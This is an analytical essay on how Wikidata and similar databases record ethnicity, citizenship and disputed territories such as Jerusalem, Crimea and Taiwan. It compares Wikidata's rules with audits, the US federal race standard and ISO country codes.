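Wikidata's editors have entered a gender for millions of people without a source, but they set a much stricter rule for ethnicity. The description in Wikidata's *ethnic group (P172)* records a consensus that using this property takes "a VERY high standard of proof". Editors should generally fill it in only if the person claims the ethnicity, scholars widely agree on it, or the person is a fictional character portrayed that way. About one person in a hundred has an ethnic group listed. CityGraph's *ethnic group (P172)*, in a knowledge base at New York University Abu Dhabi, repeats Wikidata's definition almost word for word.

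Wikidata's separate property *country of citizenship (P27)* is much fuller. It defines the value as a country that recognises the person as its citizen, and whether a country does so is a question of law. The English description contains no request for proof, although an instruction in Chinese recommends adding a reference.

### Two meanings of "nationality"

In everyday English, "nationality" can mean the state that issues a person's passport or the people to which a person belongs. Wikidata's editors give each property alternative names to help others find it, including "nationality" for P27 and "(cultural) nationality" for P172. The alternative names for P172 also include "race", "culture", "people" and "tribal affiliation". When an editor enters "African American" under P172, the statement doesn't show whether the editor meant a race, a culture or an ancestry.

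An editor who wants to record that a novelist is Basque cannot do so under P27 (country of citizenship), because editors have added a note there that the Basque Country is not a country. The editor can enter Spain without further evidence, but may enter "Basques" under P172 (ethnic group) only if the novelist claims that identity or scholars agree on it. For a Castilian novelist, "Spain" already matches what most readers would call the novelist's nationality. Wikipedia's *Equity lists/Nationality*, a page where volunteers list people from under-represented countries, warns that Wikidata's labels may not match how readers think of nationalities.

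FactGrid, a knowledge base for historical research, separates the two meanings more clearly. It uses *Country of citizenship (P616)* only "in the legal sense" and directs editors to another property, which it describes as freer, for ethnic or regional identity. An editor could use that second property to record which country the invented sculptor Sam Oriel feels part of.

### Which countries count

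Wikidata's editors do not want certain countries entered as a citizenship, and have attached notes to them. Like other constraints, these notes only produce warnings. Many of them concern history. Austria-Hungary had no common citizenship, so an editor should choose its Austrian or Hungarian half. Ancient Greece was never a single state, so an editor should choose one of its small states, such as Athens or Sparta.

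The notes are inconsistent about when one state ends and another begins. For Yugoslavia, they list five citizenships between 1918 and 2003, so a woman who was born in Belgrade in 1920 and died there in 2000 could have all five without ever moving. One of the five begins in 1929, when the king renamed the country, but for Hungary and Austria editors ruled out values that mark only a change in the official name. A program that infers migration from the number of citizenships would therefore wrongly classify the woman from Belgrade as a frequent migrant, but not a woman from Budapest who lived through a change in Hungary's name.

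Under the notes, editors should enter the People's Republic of China as the citizenship of people born in Hong Kong after 1 July 1997 and British Hong Kong for those born before. Someone born there in 1970 who still lives there would therefore be listed as a citizen of a colony that no longer exists, whatever passport they hold. The note on Taiwan directs editors to the same Wikidata item in every language, but the English text calls it "Taiwan" and the Chinese text calls it the Republic of China.

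Another note says that Tibet is not a country, which takes a side in a dispute over sovereignty. Editors were more cautious about the regions in the Pokémon games, which may or may not be countries: "Better to not touch the subject at all". The notes on Tibet, the Basque Country and Hong Kong are recent and do not appear in the November 2024 version of Wikidata's *country of citizenship (P27)*.

### Dissolved states and stateless people

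Haider, Cypionka and Teich (2026), in *Linking Speakers of the German Parliament to Wikidata*, matched all 4,325 people who spoke in the Bundestag between 1949 and 2021 to their Wikidata entries. Of the 4,309 with a listed citizenship, 4,294 had Germany as a value and 241 had the German Democratic Republic, the former East Germany, so at least 226 had both. Start and end dates would show that most of these people passed from one state to the other, but truthy statements omit dates, which makes the same people look like dual citizens.

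Stateless people pose the opposite problem, since no country fits the definition of P27. An editor can enter Wikidata's "no value" marker, but a simple query for citizenship returns no country for that person, just as it returns none for someone whose citizenship nobody has looked up. To find stateless people, a user has to search for the marker itself, which works only where editors have entered it.

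### The unrecorded majority

Haider and colleagues list every Wikidata property recorded for at least 1% of the Bundestag's speakers. The list includes burial places and Flickr accounts but not ethnic group, so at most 43 of the 4,325 speakers have an ethnic group recorded, while 86% have a native language recorded. The schema allows editors to enter "Germans" as the ethnic group of a German chancellor, but hardly anyone does, presumably because it seems too obvious to mention and the chancellor has never claimed it.

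People notice ethnicity mainly when it differs from the majority's. Wikipedia's WikiProject Ethnic groups, whose volunteers coordinate articles on the subject, observes that almost every biography of someone outside their country's majority already mentions their ethnicity. Wikidata's strict rule may strengthen this habit, because editors can more easily find the required proof for members of minorities. They are more likely to have spoken publicly about their ethnicity, and scholars are more likely to have written about it.

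### Kronk's audit of August 2026

Kronk made the most recent count of both properties after downloading data on 6,505,428 people on 6 August 2026. Of these, 78,065 (1.20%) had an ethnic group recorded and 2,489,203 (38.26%) had a citizenship recorded. In October 2014, Klein and Konieczny had found an ethnic group for 0.30% of 2.6 million people and a citizenship for 41.44% (*Gender Gap Through Time and Space*, 2015).

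Four values accounted for two-thirds of the people with a recorded ethnic group. African Americans made up 22.4% of these people, Han Chinese 18.2%, Ashkenazi Jews 14.1% and Euro-Americans 12.8%. The United States was the most common citizenship, at 9.54%, followed by Germany at 6.53%, Japan at 6.46%, France at 5.77%, Indonesia at 4.07% and Norway at 3.39%. Western Europe and North America had about 53% of the citizenship statements but 14% of the world's population. Kronk describes these countries as over-represented 5.5 times, though the two percentages give a ratio of 3.8.

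The share of women also varied between ethnic groups, from 12.6% among Bengalis and 14.8% among Arabs to 36.5% among African Americans and 42.1% among Afro-Germans. The Bengali and Arab figures need checking, because Kronk gives the same percentages for people who speak or write Bengali and Arabic.

Kronk also examined why values were missing. Statisticians call data "missing completely at random" if the gaps are unrelated to the people concerned, and "missing at random" if the gaps depend only on other recorded facts, for instance if editors neglected everyone born before 1900 regardless of ethnicity. Data are "missing not at random" if the gaps depend on the missing value itself, for instance if editors leave ethnicity blank more often for white Americans than for Black Americans.

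Tests ruled out completely random gaps for every property. Kronk then modelled how well other facts predicted a gap for 200,000 people. These facts included a person's sex, whether they were born after 1900, whether their citizenship lay outside the Global South, and how many Wikipedias had an article on them. Kronk concludes from these models that citizenship tends to be missing at random and ethnic group not at random, but acknowledges that the models cannot prove this because a proof would require the missing values.

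Wikidata has almost twice as many people marked African American as Euro-American, although white Americans outnumber Black Americans several times over. If ethnic groups were missing at random, this order would not be reversed, even if the share of missing values varied by country, sex or date of birth. The entries that record an ethnic group are therefore a poor guide to the ethnicity of people whose entries don't.

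For sexual orientation, Kronk could repeat the analysis assuming that everyone without a stated orientation was heterosexual. Ethnicity has no such default, because the majority group differs from country to country, and some countries have no majority.

### What the audit left out

Kronk's data cannot include everyone in Wikidata. In April 2022, Metilli and Paolini had already counted about 7.5 million people with a stated gender, a million more than Kronk's total, which also includes people without one. In autumn 2022, a search on Wikidata's query service returned 10,298,074 humans, according to *Exploring Wikidata Through Queries*, course material from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. That search included subclasses of "human" and may have counted some people twice. But unless editors have since deleted millions of entries, Kronk's download covered less than two-thirds of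 the people in Wikidata.

Kronk also reports 5,178,210 citizenship statements, which is oddly high at about two for each person who has any. Most people have one citizenship, and even among the Bundestag's speakers, with their East German past, the two most common values add up to only 1.05 per person. Kronk's program may have counted rows from a query that paired each citizenship with several other values, as in the four rows for Sam Oriel. Or it may have left many people out of its count, since editors had already used P27 4.8 million times by mid-2024, according to Wikipedia's equity lists.

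Kronk's percentages could still be roughly right if the people missing from the download resemble those in it. Citizenship has 4.8 million uses among at least ten million people, so its share is below one-half, which is compatible with 38%. There is no such check for ethnic group, but its share could reach 5% only if the missing people were far more likely to have an ethnic group recorded than those in the download.

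### From fifty ethnic groups to seven races

Researchers who want to study race in Wikidata have to build the categories themselves. In *Analyzing Race and Country of Citizenship Bias in Wikidata*, Shaik, Ilievski and Morstatter (2021) took the 50 most frequent values of P172, which covered about 90% of the results, and sorted them by hand into seven races. They started from five categories in the US government's standard and added Hispanic/Latino and Middle Eastern. They then compared the results with an external estimate of the world's population.

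| Race | % in Wikidata, among people with a stated ethnic group | % of world population |
|---|---|---|
| White | 37.63 | 17.80 |
| Black | 18.60 | 14.83 |
| Asian | 39.35 | 31.14 |
| Middle Eastern | 2.37 | 24.57 |
| Indigenous to America | 0.82 | 3.71 |
| Hispanic/Latino | 1.15 | no figure |
| Pacific Islander | 0.18 | no figure |

Shaik and colleagues conclude that Wikidata over-represents white people and under-represents all other races, but in their own figures the shares of Black and Asian people are also above the world estimate. That estimate is doubtful. It classes almost a quarter of humanity as Middle Eastern, yet when Shaik and colleagues sorted countries by region, they gave the Middle East 5.55% of the world's population. Their source for race probably used a much wider category, perhaps one that included South Asians. If so, Bengalis could be counted as Asian in the Wikidata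 figures but as Middle Eastern in the world estimate.

Every value required a decision of this kind. Ashkenazi Jews, for example, could be classed as White or Middle Eastern. Two analysts with the same facts about Jewish history could choose differently, so the choice is a value judgment. It would also visibly change the result, because Ashkenazi Jews make up one in seven of the people with a stated ethnic group in Kronk's data.

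The bigger problem is that editors rarely record the majority's ethnicity. Among scientists with a stated ethnic group, Shaik and colleagues found that 83.95% were white, 9.05% Black and 1.10% Asian. If editors leave out the ethnicity of most white scientists, the true share of white scientists is higher. If they also do this for most Chinese and Japanese scientists, the reported share of Asian scientists is too low. These data don't show how far the two errors cancel out.

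*Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 45 papers on gaps in Wikidata, reports that white people make up 37% of Wikidata's human entries. However, Shaik and colleagues measured that share only among the small minority of entries with a stated ethnicity, after sorting the ethnicities by hand.

Their results for citizenship rest on many more entries. Europeans made up 57.10% of the people in Wikidata and 8.80% of the world's population. The method also affected these results. Shaik and colleagues used only the 50 most frequent countries and reported Africa's share as 0.00%, presumably because no country they classed as African was among the 50. They also compared people of all periods with people alive today, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

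### Nine cultures

Klein and Konieczny instead wanted to compare the share of women among biographies from different parts of the world. Few entries had an ethnic group, and many lacked a citizenship or a birthplace, so they combined all three into a new variable called "culture". They took its nine values from a map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel: English-speaking, Latin America, Catholic Europe, Protestant Europe, African, Islamic, South Asian, Orthodox and Confucian. They were able to assign a culture to 45.2% of the biographies.

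Two people hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, assigned each citizenship and ethnic group to a culture. They agreed in 68% of cases, and Klein and Konieczny settled the rest by hand. The workers' instructions were to classify mixed terms by the adjective, so "British Raj" was classed as English-speaking. An Indian whose only citizenship in Wikidata was that of the British Raj was therefore not counted as South Asian. Ancient Greeks were classed as Orthodox, although they lived centuries before the Orthodox Church existed.

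Klein and Konieczny call the labels historically unsound for early periods, but add that over 98.5% of the people with a known date of birth were born after 1500. That answers the objection about ancient Greece but not the one about India. The disagreement between the coders may matter less than it seems, because it could mostly concern values that few people have. Klein and Konieczny also report that birthplace, citizenship and ethnic group never pointed to different cultures. This is harder to accept, because around half a million people had both a birthplace and a citizenship, and some of them must have emigrated from one cultural region to another.

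The study found that women's share of biographies ranged from about 12% to 27% across cultures and was highest in the Confucian and South Asian groups. Readers cannot tell from this result that an instruction about adjectives helped determine who counted as South Asian. Wikidata has no field for a person's culture in this sense, so the analysts made that judgment afterwards, in a table they created.

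### The US federal standard

Governments make such tables too, but they publish the rules and usually let people answer for themselves. US agencies that collect data on race and ethnicity follow a standard from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. According to OMB's *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*, the categories are "socio-political constructs", not biological ones, and no agency has to collect the data. The standard only makes the answers comparable when an agency does ask.

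The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) traces the directive's history. The 1977 version had four races and a separate choice between Hispanic and non-Hispanic origin. People of mixed background went into the category that best matched how their community saw them. In 1997, OMB made self-identification the preferred method, although observers could still classify people where that was more practical. The 2024 revision merged the two questions into one, required more detailed answers by default, and set seven minimum categories. OMB (2024) also made "Middle Eastern or North African" a category separate from White.

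Evidence supported these changes. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* explains that Hispanic, Middle Eastern and North African respondents had regularly ticked "some other race", so agencies could not tell who they were. In a Census Bureau experiment run with the 2010 census, more people answered a combined question than a separate one on Hispanic origin. Testing can show which form gets more usable answers, but whether people with roots in Egypt should count as a separate group is not a factual question, since no one disputes where Egypt is.

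### An Egyptian American before and after

Mariam is an invented American whose parents came from Egypt. She has only US citizenship and has never spoken publicly about her ethnicity.

| | 1997 standard | 2024 standard | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | not Hispanic; White | Middle Eastern or North African (Egyptian) | citizen of the United States; ethnic group blank |
| Who chooses | usually Mariam | usually Mariam | any editor |
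| What the public sees | totals | totals | Mariam's name and entry |

Under the new standard, Mariam moves from the White total to another, although nothing about her has changed. Likewise, Bea, the trans novelist, disappeared from a list of women when editors removed a subclass link. Mariam can also tick both boxes if she considers herself white and Middle Eastern.

The effect on national statistics could be large but is hard to predict. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian, 2026) reports Pew Research Center estimates of 3.1 to 5.2 million people in 2024, depending on whether one counts ancestry, race or language. The White total would probably fall by less than that, because some of these people had been ticking "some other race" and others would tick both "White" and "Middle Eastern or North African".

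In Wikidata, the blank is missing information, which an editor could add if Mariam gave an interview about her background. The editor would have to choose between values such as "Egyptians", "Copts" and "Arabs", and Mariam might accept one and reject another.

### The standard in 2026

The 2024 standard took effect in March of that year and remains in force, but OMB has given agencies more time to apply it. Agencies originally had to submit plans by September 2025. OMB (2025) moved this deadline to March 2026, and OMB (2026) moved it to 28 March 2027. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, agencies now have until 28 September 2029 to bring their data into line with the standard, six months longer than before.

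The census may not use the new categories. Talking Points Memo reported that the Census Bureau had dropped its plan to apply them. In September the Bureau proposed a rule, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), that would go further and restrict demographic questions. NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) describes this as a plan to stop asking about race in 2030 and expects legal challenges. By early November the proposal had drawn more than 108,000 public comments, according to Emarat Al Youm's *لأول مرة منذ 236 عاماً* (2026). The government has changed how it measures race many times since the first census in 1790. Mandapat (2025), in *Counting Race*, reports that Americans disagree about whether it should ask about race.

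### Whether to record ethnicity

The main argument for recording ethnicity is that nobody can measure discrimination without it. One purpose of the 1977 standard was reporting on compliance with civil rights law. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, told the Census Bureau that it depends on reliable census data to investigate complaints about access to voting and to bring and win cases. If the census stopped recording ethnicity, a district map that weakened Latino voters would be harder to challenge.

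The same argument applies to gaps in an encyclopedia. Wikidata's editors fill in citizenship more often than ethnicity, so *SQuIREL* (2026), a framework for measuring how much Wikidata contains about an item, could compare Nigerian and British writers. Only 1% of the Nigerians had rich entries, against 15% of British women and 24% of British men, so citizenship made more difference than gender. Nobody can make the same comparison for Black and white British writers while editors leave most people's ethnicity blank.

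The Census Bureau argues the opposite for its own count, which it says should be "colorblind" and free of questions about "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race". This is reasonable for dividing seats in Congress between the states, since that calculation uses only the number of people. But governments also use census results to draw voting districts, and MALDEF argues that race matters there.

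Opponents of recording ethnicity in Wikidata have a stronger case than opponents of the census question, because Wikidata publishes names. If Kronk's figures are right, anyone can download a list of about 11,000 people recorded as Ashkenazi Jewish. Such a list carries the same risk of harassment as a list of trans people, although many of the people on it are dead or have spoken openly about their background, and the standard of proof should keep out guesses. The volunteers of WikiProject Ethnic groups call the subject a "minefield" and warn that extreme nationalists can exploit the concept of ethnicity.

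The second objection is that someone else may impose an identity that the person would reject. US agencies reduced this risk in 1997 when they began to rely on the person's own view of their identity instead of the community's. Wikidata accepts either the person's own claim or agreement among scholars. Scholars are often the only available judges for people of the distant past, but they may apply a category that did not exist at the time. The rule does not specify whose view takes precedence when a living person disagrees with the scholars.

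Wikidata's high standard of proof partly addresses both objections, but it also means that the ethnic group field is filled in mostly for people whose ethnicity others have found worth discussing. Having the field filled in therefore tends to mark someone as different from the majority. Filling it in for members of the majority would correct this, but few German politicians, for example, have had a reason to declare that they are ethnically German.

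## Jerusalem, Crimea and other disputed territories

Wikidata's editors rule out certain countries for places as well as for people. The property *country (P17)* records the sovereign state that a place is in, and it has many of the same notes as the citizenship property, including the one against using Tibet as a value. The right value is obvious for most cities, but less so for Jerusalem and Crimea, which more than one government claims, or for Taiwan and Kosovo, which many governments do not recognize as states.

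### From Wikipedia to Google's fact box

In November 2015, a Google search for Jerusalem returned a box of facts with "Capital of Israel" under the city's name. Heather Ford and Mark Graham, who study the internet at the universities of Leeds and Oxford, wanted to know where those words came from. Both Israel and the State of Palestine claim the city as their capital, and Ford (2015) wrote in *Semantic Cities* that no government except Israel's accepted the Israeli claim. Google had named Wikipedia, the CIA World Factbook and Freebase, a public knowledge base it owned, among its sources. So Ford and Graham compared how the Arabic, Hebrew and English editions of Wikipedia represented Jerusalem, then looked at Wikidata, Freebase and Google (Graham, *Semantic Cities*, 2016).

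A Wikipedia article can cover the war of 1967, Israel's annexation of East Jerusalem and the position of each side. Readers who doubt a sentence can check its footnote, mark it as needing a citation, rewrite it or argue about it on the discussion page. Google's box has one line for the city's status. Ford and Graham describe four effects of moving facts from Wikipedia to the box.

The most obvious problem with recording disputed territories in a knowledge base is a loss of nuance. Graham (2015), in *Why Does Google Say Jerusalem Is the Capital of Israel?*, writes that the problem is more that there are several truths about the city, which are hard to fit into a single database entry, than that one view is true and another false.

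Facts also lose their sources. Ford and Graham (2016), in *Provenance, Power and Place*, looked up Oxford on Google and found a population figure without a source. Clicking on it showed the same number in larger type and a link to Wikipedia's article, which gave a different, more recent figure. At that time, half of all Wikidata statements had no reference, and another 30% credited only Wikipedia, without naming an article. Ford and Graham attribute this partly to bots that copied data from Wikipedia and partly to confusion about copyright. Wikidata's licence lets anyone reuse the data without attribution.

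People also lose some of their power to contest what they read. Google's users could click "Wrong?" above the word "Jerusalem" and send a complaint, but they received no reply. Anyone can edit Wikidata, but a single entry serves more than 250 language editions of Wikipedia, and editing it takes more technical skill than editing Wikipedia. Ford and Graham borrow a standard from the economist Amartya Sen, who judges development by what people are able to do. By that standard, residents of Jerusalem are worse off if they can no longer help describe their city, even when the description is accurate.

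Finally, Google adapts results to each user, who cannot see how they differ from what other people get.

The path from Wikipedia to Google is partly inferred, because Google did not answer questions about where its facts came from. Graham acknowledges that it is often unclear whether a statement came from Wikidata or Freebase at all. Of the four effects, only the loss of nuance has much to do with the schema. Wikidata already had a place for references in 2016, so the missing references were gaps in coverage. The unanswered complaints and the personalised results came from how Google ran its search engine.

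Ford's point about recognition is also out of date. The United States recognised Jerusalem as Israel's capital in December 2017. PolGeoNow (2017), a news site about political geography, found that perhaps only Vanuatu and Taiwan also did so unconditionally, but it could not make a full list. There is no official register of such positions, so somebody has to interpret governments' announcements. At least six countries now have embassies in the city (the United States, Guatemala, Honduras, Papua New Guinea, Paraguay and Kosovo), according to doc.surf's *Status of Jerusalem*, while most UN members still want negotiations to settle its status. Taiwan and Kosovo are themselves disputed, so anyone counting the countries that recognise Jerusalem as the capital must first decide which governments to include.

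### What a "country" field leaves out

An encyclopedia article can describe a dispute without taking a side, but "country" and "capital of" both take a place as their value. Wikidata's "no value" and "unknown value" markers do not help, because neither describes a question to which two governments give firm but conflicting answers.

Wikidata's schema still lets editors record the dispute by entering both answers. They can also assign a place to a class for disputed territories. CityGraph's *disputed territory (Q35567)*, which links to Wikidata's class, defines it as a territory whose status is controversial between two or more existing states. Crimea fits this definition because both Russia and Ukraine are established states. However, an editor who uses the class for a dispute between Serbia and Kosovo has already accepted Kosovo as a state.

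Other Wikidata rules encourage editors to settle on a single answer. For some properties, editors expect one "best" value, such as the current mayor of Berlin. If an entry has several values of normal rank, Wikidata's *Help:Property constraints portal/Single best value* suggests choosing the best one "by your best judgment" and marking it as preferred. This works for mayors, but for a disputed city it would conflict with Wikidata's guidance on ranks, under which editors must not use a rank to assert their own view.

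A knowledge base can avoid the choice by leaving the country out. CityGraph's *Jerusalem (Q397)* describes Jerusalem as a city in the Middle East that is holy to the three Abrahamic religions. Few people would object to that description, but it does not help someone who wants a list of cities by country.

### Three ways to record a disputed port

Tarn is an invented port with 80,000 inhabitants. Estmark governed it from 1920 until 1996, when Norland's army took it. Norland has governed it since, but Estmark still claims it, and most other governments support Estmark's claim. Editors could record Tarn's country in three ways.

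| Model | What editors enter | Full query | Truthy query |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value | Norland | Norland | Norland |
| Equal values | Norland; Estmark (both normal rank) | Norland (normal); Estmark (normal) | Norland; Estmark |
| Ranked values | Estmark (preferred, from 1920, disputed by Norland); Norland (normal, from 1996, disputed by Estmark) | both values with ranks, dates and disputants | Estmark |

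When a record allows only one country, the editor has to choose between the government in control and the one that most others recognise. Databases have made opposite choices for Crimea. The *Crimea* entry in the collections database of Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum, lists the country as Ukraine. The University of Sydney's *Crimea* entry lists it as the Russian Federation, next to a field that rates the certainty of the location as "high confidence". The rating presumably concerns where Crimea is, but a reader could easily think it covers the country too. A gazetteer from the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency lists a single country code, ISR, for the district of Jerusalem.

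If both values have equal rank, even a truthy query returns both countries. But the result does not show that the countries disagree, so Tarn looks the same as an island that two countries govern jointly. A program that adds up population by country will also count Tarn's 80,000 people twice. OpenStreetMap, a world map built by volunteers, faced this problem after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Its data working group, which handles disputes between mappers, kept the peninsula inside both Ukraine and Russia and marked it as disputed. The OpenStreetMap Foundation announced this as a short-term measure and warned that a region in two countries might cause problems for people who used the data.

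Ranked values store the most information, but the truthy result is as one-sided as with a single value, and in this case it gives the opposite answer. Choosing the preferred rank is harder because it can mean either "most current" or "consensus". For Tarn, "most current" suggests Norland, which took control most recently, while "consensus" suggests Estmark. Two careful editors could follow the rule and reach different results.

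Editors can reduce the damage by adding dates and the "statement disputed by" qualifier to both values while keeping them at the same rank. A full query then returns both values with their qualifiers, and a truthy query returns two countries instead of one. The population total would still be wrong, and users of the truthy data would still not know why there are two values.

A database can also divide the place itself. The *Jerusalem* entry in MusicBrainz, a music database, splits the city into an eastern part in Palestine and a western part in Israel. Each part then has exactly one country, so both kinds of query work. But this division is not neutral, since Israel regards the whole city as its capital.

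### How Wikidata handles Crimea and Taiwan

Wikidata also has a short free-text description for each item, which can express more than a field. The *Crimea* page on Wikimedia Commons, Wikipedia's sister project for images, has an information box of the kind that draws on Wikidata. In 2024 the box described the peninsula as disputed between Ukraine "(de jure)" and Russia "(de facto)", which separates the legal claim from actual control. A person can read this distinction, but a program that queries Crimea's country will not retrieve it.

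The notes on citizenship allow Taiwan as a value, so editors treat it as a country that can have citizens, even though it is not a UN member. The notes for places exclude the Palestinian National Authority on the grounds that it is a government and not a country, but this leaves open whether an editor may enter the State of Palestine.

Even when Wikidata's editors record a dispute carefully, a programmer may settle it later in software that uses the data. wikirepo, a software library that downloads values of the "country" property, has a list of "fixes" in its code. One of them pairs Abkhazia with Georgia, from which it broke away. Someone who uses the library to build a table of countries gets the programmer's decision along with Wikidata's data.

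### ISO 3166 and Taiwan

Many organisations avoid such decisions by adopting a ready-made list, usually ISO 3166. This standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) assigns codes to countries, such as FR for France. Postal services, banks, passport readers and internet domains use the codes. ISO's *The International Standard for country codes and codes for their subdivisions* explains that the names come from UN sources. Generally, only UN members and some of their dependencies can get a code.

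The code TW stands for "Taiwan, Province of China". The label dates from 1974, as a member of Taiwan's government watchdog points out in Eye on Taiwan's *Taiwan urged to address mislabeling by ISO as part of China*. Taiwan had lost its UN seat three years earlier. Its government sued ISO in Geneva in 2007. A Swiss federal court declined in 2010 to decide the case because it considered the suit political, which left the label in place. Taiwan Today's *Swiss court backs Taiwan's ISO stance* (2010) presents the decision as a success. According to Taiwan's foreign ministry, the judges had accepted that Taiwan was entitled to sue.

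Other organisations copy the label without necessarily having a view about Taiwan. *TW*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, repeats it and cites ISO. A Linux user found it in a package of country names and reported it as an error in Alpine Linux's *iso-codes package contains wrong official name for Taiwan*. Chng (2025), an opinion piece in the magazine *New Bloom*, describes Taiwanese travellers' frustration at having to select "Taiwan, Province of China" from a menu to book a hotel or register for a conference. Many of these companies are surprised to learn about the problem and quickly correct it, which suggests that they never chose the label, although their customers reasonably read it as the company's position.

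ISO has a good practical reason for relying on the UN. Before 1974, organisations had their own country codes, which did not always match. If ISO judged each government's legitimacy itself, countries that disagreed with its judgments might go back to using their own lists. But following the UN means adopting the UN's position, which is disputed in Taiwan's case. The rule also has exceptions, since Taiwan has a country code without being a UN member. ISO explains that some entries that do not meet its current definition remain because of the standard's history. Taiwan also has the code CN-TW in the part of the standard that lists the provinces of China.

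A company that objects to the label can store the code TW and display "Taiwan" without abandoning the standard, since ISO states that the standard does not define the names of countries. ICANNWiki's *Property:Has country* (2025), from a reference work on internet governance, takes its names from ISO with some editorial changes. But the company still has to choose a name, and the critics do not agree on one. Chng wants "Taiwan", while the Linux user wants "Republic of China".

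Kosovo has no official ISO country code. ISO leaves some codes free for users to define, and many organisations use one of these, XK, for Kosovo. ISO warns that such codes are not compatible between organisations, since each can define them differently. If a form accepts only official codes, a customer in Pristina cannot enter their country correctly, and adding more data would not fix this.

### Control without endorsement

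Defenders of one-value databases reply that people need answers to simple questions. A courier needs to know whose customs officers will inspect a parcel, and a phone needs to show the local time. An editor can list Russia as the country of Crimea to record who governs the peninsula without endorsing the annexation, much as a historian can write that Germany controlled Paris in 1942.

OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Disputed territories* sets out the general rule that mappers draw borders according to the actual situation, not a preferred one. For Crimea, the data working group eventually abandoned its compromise, recognised Russian control and took "no stance" on whether it was legal. The OpenStreetMap Foundation reversed this decision without explanation, according to OpenStreetMap Wiki's *WikiProject Crimea*. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, mappers saw no reason to redraw the borders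 daily to follow the front line.

One critic of OpenStreetMap's decision on Crimea argued that the project had never settled a dispute by control alone. Russia also controls Transnistria and South Ossetia, but mappers had not drawn either as part of Russia. The only difference the critic could see was that Russia had declared Crimea its own. If the critic is right, the mappers gave weight to Russia's legal claim, even though their stated reason was control.

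The best-documented example of this confusion is Natural Earth, a free set of map data that many programmers use by default for world maps. Since 2017 it has shown Crimea as part of Russia rather than as a separate, undecided region. The Ukrainian developer zverok (2024), in *The problem of county borders in Natural Earth dataset*, calls this hypocrisy and stresses that it was deliberate. Natural Earth's policy is to draw borders according to who controls the land. But Dobrovolsky, in *Why AI believes Crimea is Russian* (2026), found Russia listed in a field called "SOVEREIGNT", next to Crimea's ISO code as a region of Ukraine.

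A label that refers to sovereignty is misleading when the value under it was chosen by who controls the territory. The mistake spreads because programmers download the four most popular map packages that use Natural Earth more than 20 million times a week. Dobrovolsky, a Ukrainian software engineer in California, found that AI coding tools also assigned Crimea to Russia when he asked them for a map. He blames Russian propaganda, but Natural Earth's stated policy is enough to explain the map data.

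A database can record who controls a territory without endorsing that control only if its fields separate the two. A Ukrainian and a Russian can agree that the answer for Simferopol, the Crimean capital, is Russia if the field is called "governed by", but each will read the answer in a field called "country" as a judgment about who is right.

### Separate fields for control, claim and recognition

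A database could have three fields for Tarn. "Governed by" would contain Norland, "claimed by" would contain Norland and Estmark, and "recognised as part of Estmark by" would list the governments that recognise Estmark's claim. The technical advantage over Wikidata's qualifiers is that a truthy query, which drops "statement disputed by", would return the values of all three fields, because each is a separate statement. Users would still have to know that the fields exist and query them.

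The entry for Crimea in GPTKB, a knowledge base extracted from a language model, shows that such a record is feasible. It lists Russia as the de facto administrator, Russia and Ukraine as claimants, and the UN General Assembly as having condemned the annexation. GPTKB handles Jerusalem less well. It lists the city's status as "disputed" and names East Jerusalem as the capital of the State of Palestine, but the value "East Jerusalem" links to the entry for all of Jerusalem. A program that follows the link will treat the whole city as the Palestinian capital because of an error in how GPTKB identifies places, not in its fields.

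Some OpenStreetMap mappers already use separate fields for who claims a territory and who disputes the claim. The community rejected the formal proposal for these fields, but they remain in use on a number of borders, according to the OpenStreetMap Wiki. Mappers enter the parties by their ISO codes. Western Sahara has an official code but Kosovo does not, so ISO's list still limits a scheme meant to represent every side.

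Any such scheme needs a rule about who counts as a claimant. In March 2014, as Russia was annexing Crimea, members of a mailing list about time-zone data discussed whether to add a country called "disputed". One member, signing as paul (2014), asked, "Disputed by whom?" If anyone's claim counts, a handful of people can make their farm disputed territory by declaring it independent, but a stricter rule excludes somebody who governs real territory. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Proposal talk:Mapping disputed boundaries* discusses several thresholds, each requiring control of territory and recognition by a minimum number of UN members.

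| Minimum number of UN members | Who no longer counts |
|---|---|
| 6 | Abkhazia, South Ossetia |
| 18 | Taiwan |
| 47 | Sahrawi Arab Democratic Republic |
| 110 | Kosovo |

The data working group's existing practice matched the threshold of six. No fact about Abkhazia makes six the right number, so people who agree on who recognizes whom could still choose different thresholds. The choice is a value judgment, although a much narrower and more visible one than deciding which country Abkhazia is in. The results would also change as governments grant or withdraw recognition.

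Separate fields would address most of the complaint about lost nuance. They would also divide the dispute into parts that people can investigate. Who governs Tarn and what each government has declared are questions of fact, even if some declarations are ambiguous. The knowledge base would no longer need a field for who ought to govern Tarn. But the fields would not supply missing references or make Google answer complaints. A fact box with one line for the country would still have to take it from one of the three fields, and its designer would make that choice for every disputed place at once.

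The fields could increase the personalisation that Ford and Graham criticise. Under a guide on OpenStreetMap, mappers should record which countries recognise a claim so that software can draw a map for each country's viewpoint. Its example is Western Sahara, which Morocco claims and whose independence Algeria recognises. Users in each country would see the borders their own government accepts, and would learn of the disagreement only if the software also marked disputed borders.

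## Terrorist, rebel or head of state

A "governed by" field needs the name of a government, and people disagree about which groups count as governments. Ahmed al-Sharaa led Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), a Syrian armed group that the United States and the United Nations had put under terrorism sanctions. HTS and its allies overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and al-Sharaa became interim president the following month. Anyone who enters him in a knowledge base has to choose one or more of the labels "terrorist", "rebel leader" and "head of state".

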